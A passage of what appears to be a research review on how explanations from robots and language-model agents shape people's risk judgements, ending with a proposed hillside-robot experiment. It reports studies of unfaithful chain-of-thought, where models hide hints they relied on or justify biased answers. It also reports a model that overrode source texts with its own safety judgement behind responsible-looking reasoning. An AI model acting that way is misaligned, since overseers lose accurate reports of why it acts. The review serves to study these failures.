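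Descriptions of possible failures seem to help people, at least by their own account. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 112 people judged robots that carry out household tasks from instructions in ordinary language. Each person judged 16 tasks with a different mix of information each time, which could include the robot's success rate on that task or a similar one, a description of how it might fail, several of these, or nothing. Each kind of information made people feel better informed, and their trust rose with the stated success rate.

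That is the right response to accurate figures, and the figures in this study were all accurate because Sheidlower and colleagues presented real test results as if they were the robot's own estimates. An operator with an overconfident robot would see an inflated rate and would presumably trust the robot more, because the operator couldn't tell from the rate alone that it was wrong.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It also describes a study of brain imaging in which fluent reasons from a language model led readers to defer to wrong recommendations. This evidence is second-hand and comes from other fields, but it gives a reason to worry about prose explanations especially, since language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

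### Language models that describe another agent

Language models are an obvious way to turn a graph or a table of estimates into a sentence, and Rieder and colleagues suggested this for their shields. But the model may give the reasons a sensible agent would have had, rather than this agent's actual reasons.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this. They first fit a decision tree that imitates the agent. To explain a decision, they give a language model the chain of tests in the tree that leads to the agent's action, along with a description of the task and some examples. The model then writes an explanation based on those tests.

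The researchers tested the method on simulated rescue teams in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the real reasons for each action. Some teams cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. In scenes where both kinds of team would act the same way, a language model without the chain of tests tended to assume the agent was carrying out a rescue. In 20 such scenes from exploring teams, half with the engineer and half with the medic, it never identified the strategy. With the chain of tests, it was right in 90% of them.

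The same tendency would be a problem in the hillside example. If a language model is told only that the robot turned away from a ledge, it will very likely write that the robot was avoiding a fall, even though the robot may have turned because its radio signal was weak.

In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 4 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour. Together, these figures imply that the explanations written from examples probably left people worse at predicting the agent than no explanation did, though Zhang and colleagues don't dwell on this.

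Yet people didn't significantly prefer the better explanations to the worse ones, and they couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though they admitted it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. The tests used GPT-4 and models of about the same age, and newer models may invent less. But newer models don't make readers better at noticing inventions, so designers can't rely on readers to catch the ones that remain.

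Zhang and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees their explanations reflect how the agent decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what a pet is thinking. That seems fair for predicting the next move but much less convincing for risk, because a tree can match the agent in nearly every state and still be wrong about the few in which somebody could get hurt. They didn't ask about danger in their study, so this question remains open.

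Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, use reinforcement learning to train a language model to explain agents' decisions, with a reward that comes from a model of how people judge explanations. They report that both people and language models predicted agents' decisions more accurately with these explanations, and found them more logical and less tiring to read. The method could work for explaining risk if the reward depended on whether readers' risk estimates were accurate. If it depended only on whether an explanation seemed sound, training could just as well teach the model to write reassurance that is convincing but wrong.

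### Agents that give their own reasons

Some agents are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. If such a model drove the delivery robot, it might write "the gravel is wet, so I will go through the park". What a model writes can differ from what determines its action, even when the text looks like the agent's own explanation of risk.

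Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer by asking the same question with and without a planted hint. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint must have caused the change, and an accurate explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes similar experiments in which planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% while the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers. It also describes models that made a mistake in their written steps and then corrected it without saying so, so the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning.

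*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for mismatches without planting artificial hints, and finds a variety of them. It changes details of a question and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning would suggest. In some cases the model gives no false reason but leaves out so much that a reader couldn't have predicted what it did. The paper also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. An operator could test the robot the same way by asking, in separate conversations, whether the ledge is more dangerous than the park and whether the park is more dangerous than the ledge.

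*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. At other times it can be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on an answer. If this carries over to robots, a written calculation of whether an unfamiliar route meets the 2% limit would deserve more trust than a sentence about why the robot avoided an obviously wet ledge, because the robot could have avoided the ledge without any reasoning.

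The nearest evidence on safety reasons comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which tested whether models faithfully follow source texts that they are inclined to oppose. In 65.1% of such cases, a Claude model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The share was 96.7% on safety and social topics. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in most cases. The paper warns that the Claude model's reasoning looks responsible, so a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would not realise that the model had replaced the task with its own safety judgement.

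A robot could similarly give "it's too dangerous" as its reason for refusing a route when something else caused the refusal, and people may be slow to question a reason that sounds prudent. But this experiment was about texts. None of the studies above asked a model how risky an action was and compared its answer with what drove its choice, or with how often the action ended in harm. The general findings are reason enough to check an agent's account of risk before accepting it, but they don't show how often such accounts are wrong.

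*Position* (2026) proposes changing the factor that a model's explanation cites as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. To adapt this check to the robot, engineers could dry out the gravel in a simulator and leave everything else alone. If the robot now takes the ledge, the result supports the stated reason. If it still goes through the park, the reason was at best incomplete, although wet gravel may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient. This tests only fidelity, so the engineers would have to count falls to find out whether wet gravel is dangerous.

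### How to measure whether people judge risk better

An experiment on explanations of risk should ask people to estimate the risk and compare their answers with the actual risk. Researchers could use a robot trained to cross a simulated hillside. They would choose perhaps 40 scenes, run the robot several thousand times from each, and record how often it falls before it reaches the other side. Participants would then see each scene, read an explanation and estimate how many of the next 100 crossings would end in a fall.

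Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. One group would get no explanation, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who did not. Another would see only the failure probability, since a longer explanation is worth reading only if it helps people more than "5 in 100" does. A third would get a full explanation, and a fourth a placebic one of the same length, with true but irrelevant facts about the hill. The last group would get a full explanation that understates the risk, for instance because it relies on a badly trained critic. This group would show how far people follow a wrong explanation when the scene contains clues that it is wrong. The researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the explanation had understated the risk.

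Nobody in any group should first watch the same robots succeed or fail, as people did in the xSRL study.

Bets are a good way to make people take their answers seriously, but a coin toss is too crude for rare failures. People should bet on the robot over the coin whether they think it falls on 5% of crossings or 40%, so their choice doesn't show which they believe. The researchers could offer lotteries with different odds and the same prize. Someone who prefers the robot to a lottery that wins 90% of the time, but not to one that wins 97%, thinks the robot will fall on between 3% and 10% of crossings. Because both bets have the same prize, the choice doesn't depend on how cautious the person is.

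Scoring also needs some care. A common method takes the squared difference between the stated probability $x$ and what happened, counting a fall as 1 and a safe crossing as 0. If the true failure probability is $\rho$, the average score is

$$\rho(1-x)^2 + (1-\rho)x^2,$$

where lower is better. On the ledge, someone who correctly says 5% averages 0.0475, and someone who says the robot will never fall averages 0.05. The score barely registers the most dangerous mistake an operator could make. Since the simulator gives the true rate, it would be better to compare people's answers with that directly, and to report how often they put a risk at less than half its real size.

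*CRiDiT* (2026) measures over-trust and under-trust as the signed difference between a person's trust in a system and an estimate of how trustworthy it is. This is the right measure for a single scene, but averaging it across scenes can hide errors that cancel out. If half the scenes have no risk and half have a 10% risk, someone who answers "5 in 100" for every scene has an average difference of zero, even though they can't tell a safe path from a dangerous one. The researchers should report errors separately for safe and dangerous scenes.

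Some scenes should separate the actual hazard from the robot's estimate of it and from the safety rule. These could include a ledge that the robot still avoids after a railing is added, an icy path that no rule covers, and loose gravel whose danger the robot underestimates. For each scene, people would say how likely a fall is, how likely the robot estimates it to be, and whether a rule limited the robot's choice. A person who gives the same answer to the first two questions in the gravel scene has mistaken the robot's estimate for the actual risk.

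After the estimates, people should also decide whether to let the robot go on, because more accurate numbers don't always lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that making a system's probabilities accurate did not necessarily bring people's actions into line with them. People's actions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed probabilities for the way people tend to distort them. People usually give small probabilities too much weight, so if the true probability for the ledge is 5%, an adjusted display might show a lower number to get the right reaction to 5%. The operator might act better on this false number, but would have good reason to feel deceived on finding out.

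The timing of feedback also matters. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people worked with a system whose confidence signals were reversed. With practice, they raised their hit rate from 51% to 73% and cut their false alarms from 68% to 35%. If participants saw the result of every crossing, they could learn the risks from experience, which would make the explanations seem less important than they are. The first half of the experiment should therefore withhold results. The second half could reveal them to test whether people unlearn a misleading explanation and how many falls they need to see before they do.

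*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) shows that much of this is practical. In the preregistered study, laypeople saw 15 images of skin lesions with a system's explained predictions. They earned a bonus for accurately estimating the predictions' quality, with no reward for trusting the system more or less. Satisfaction ratings would still be worth collecting in the hillside example, at least to check whether the explanation people like best makes them underestimate the danger of the ledge.
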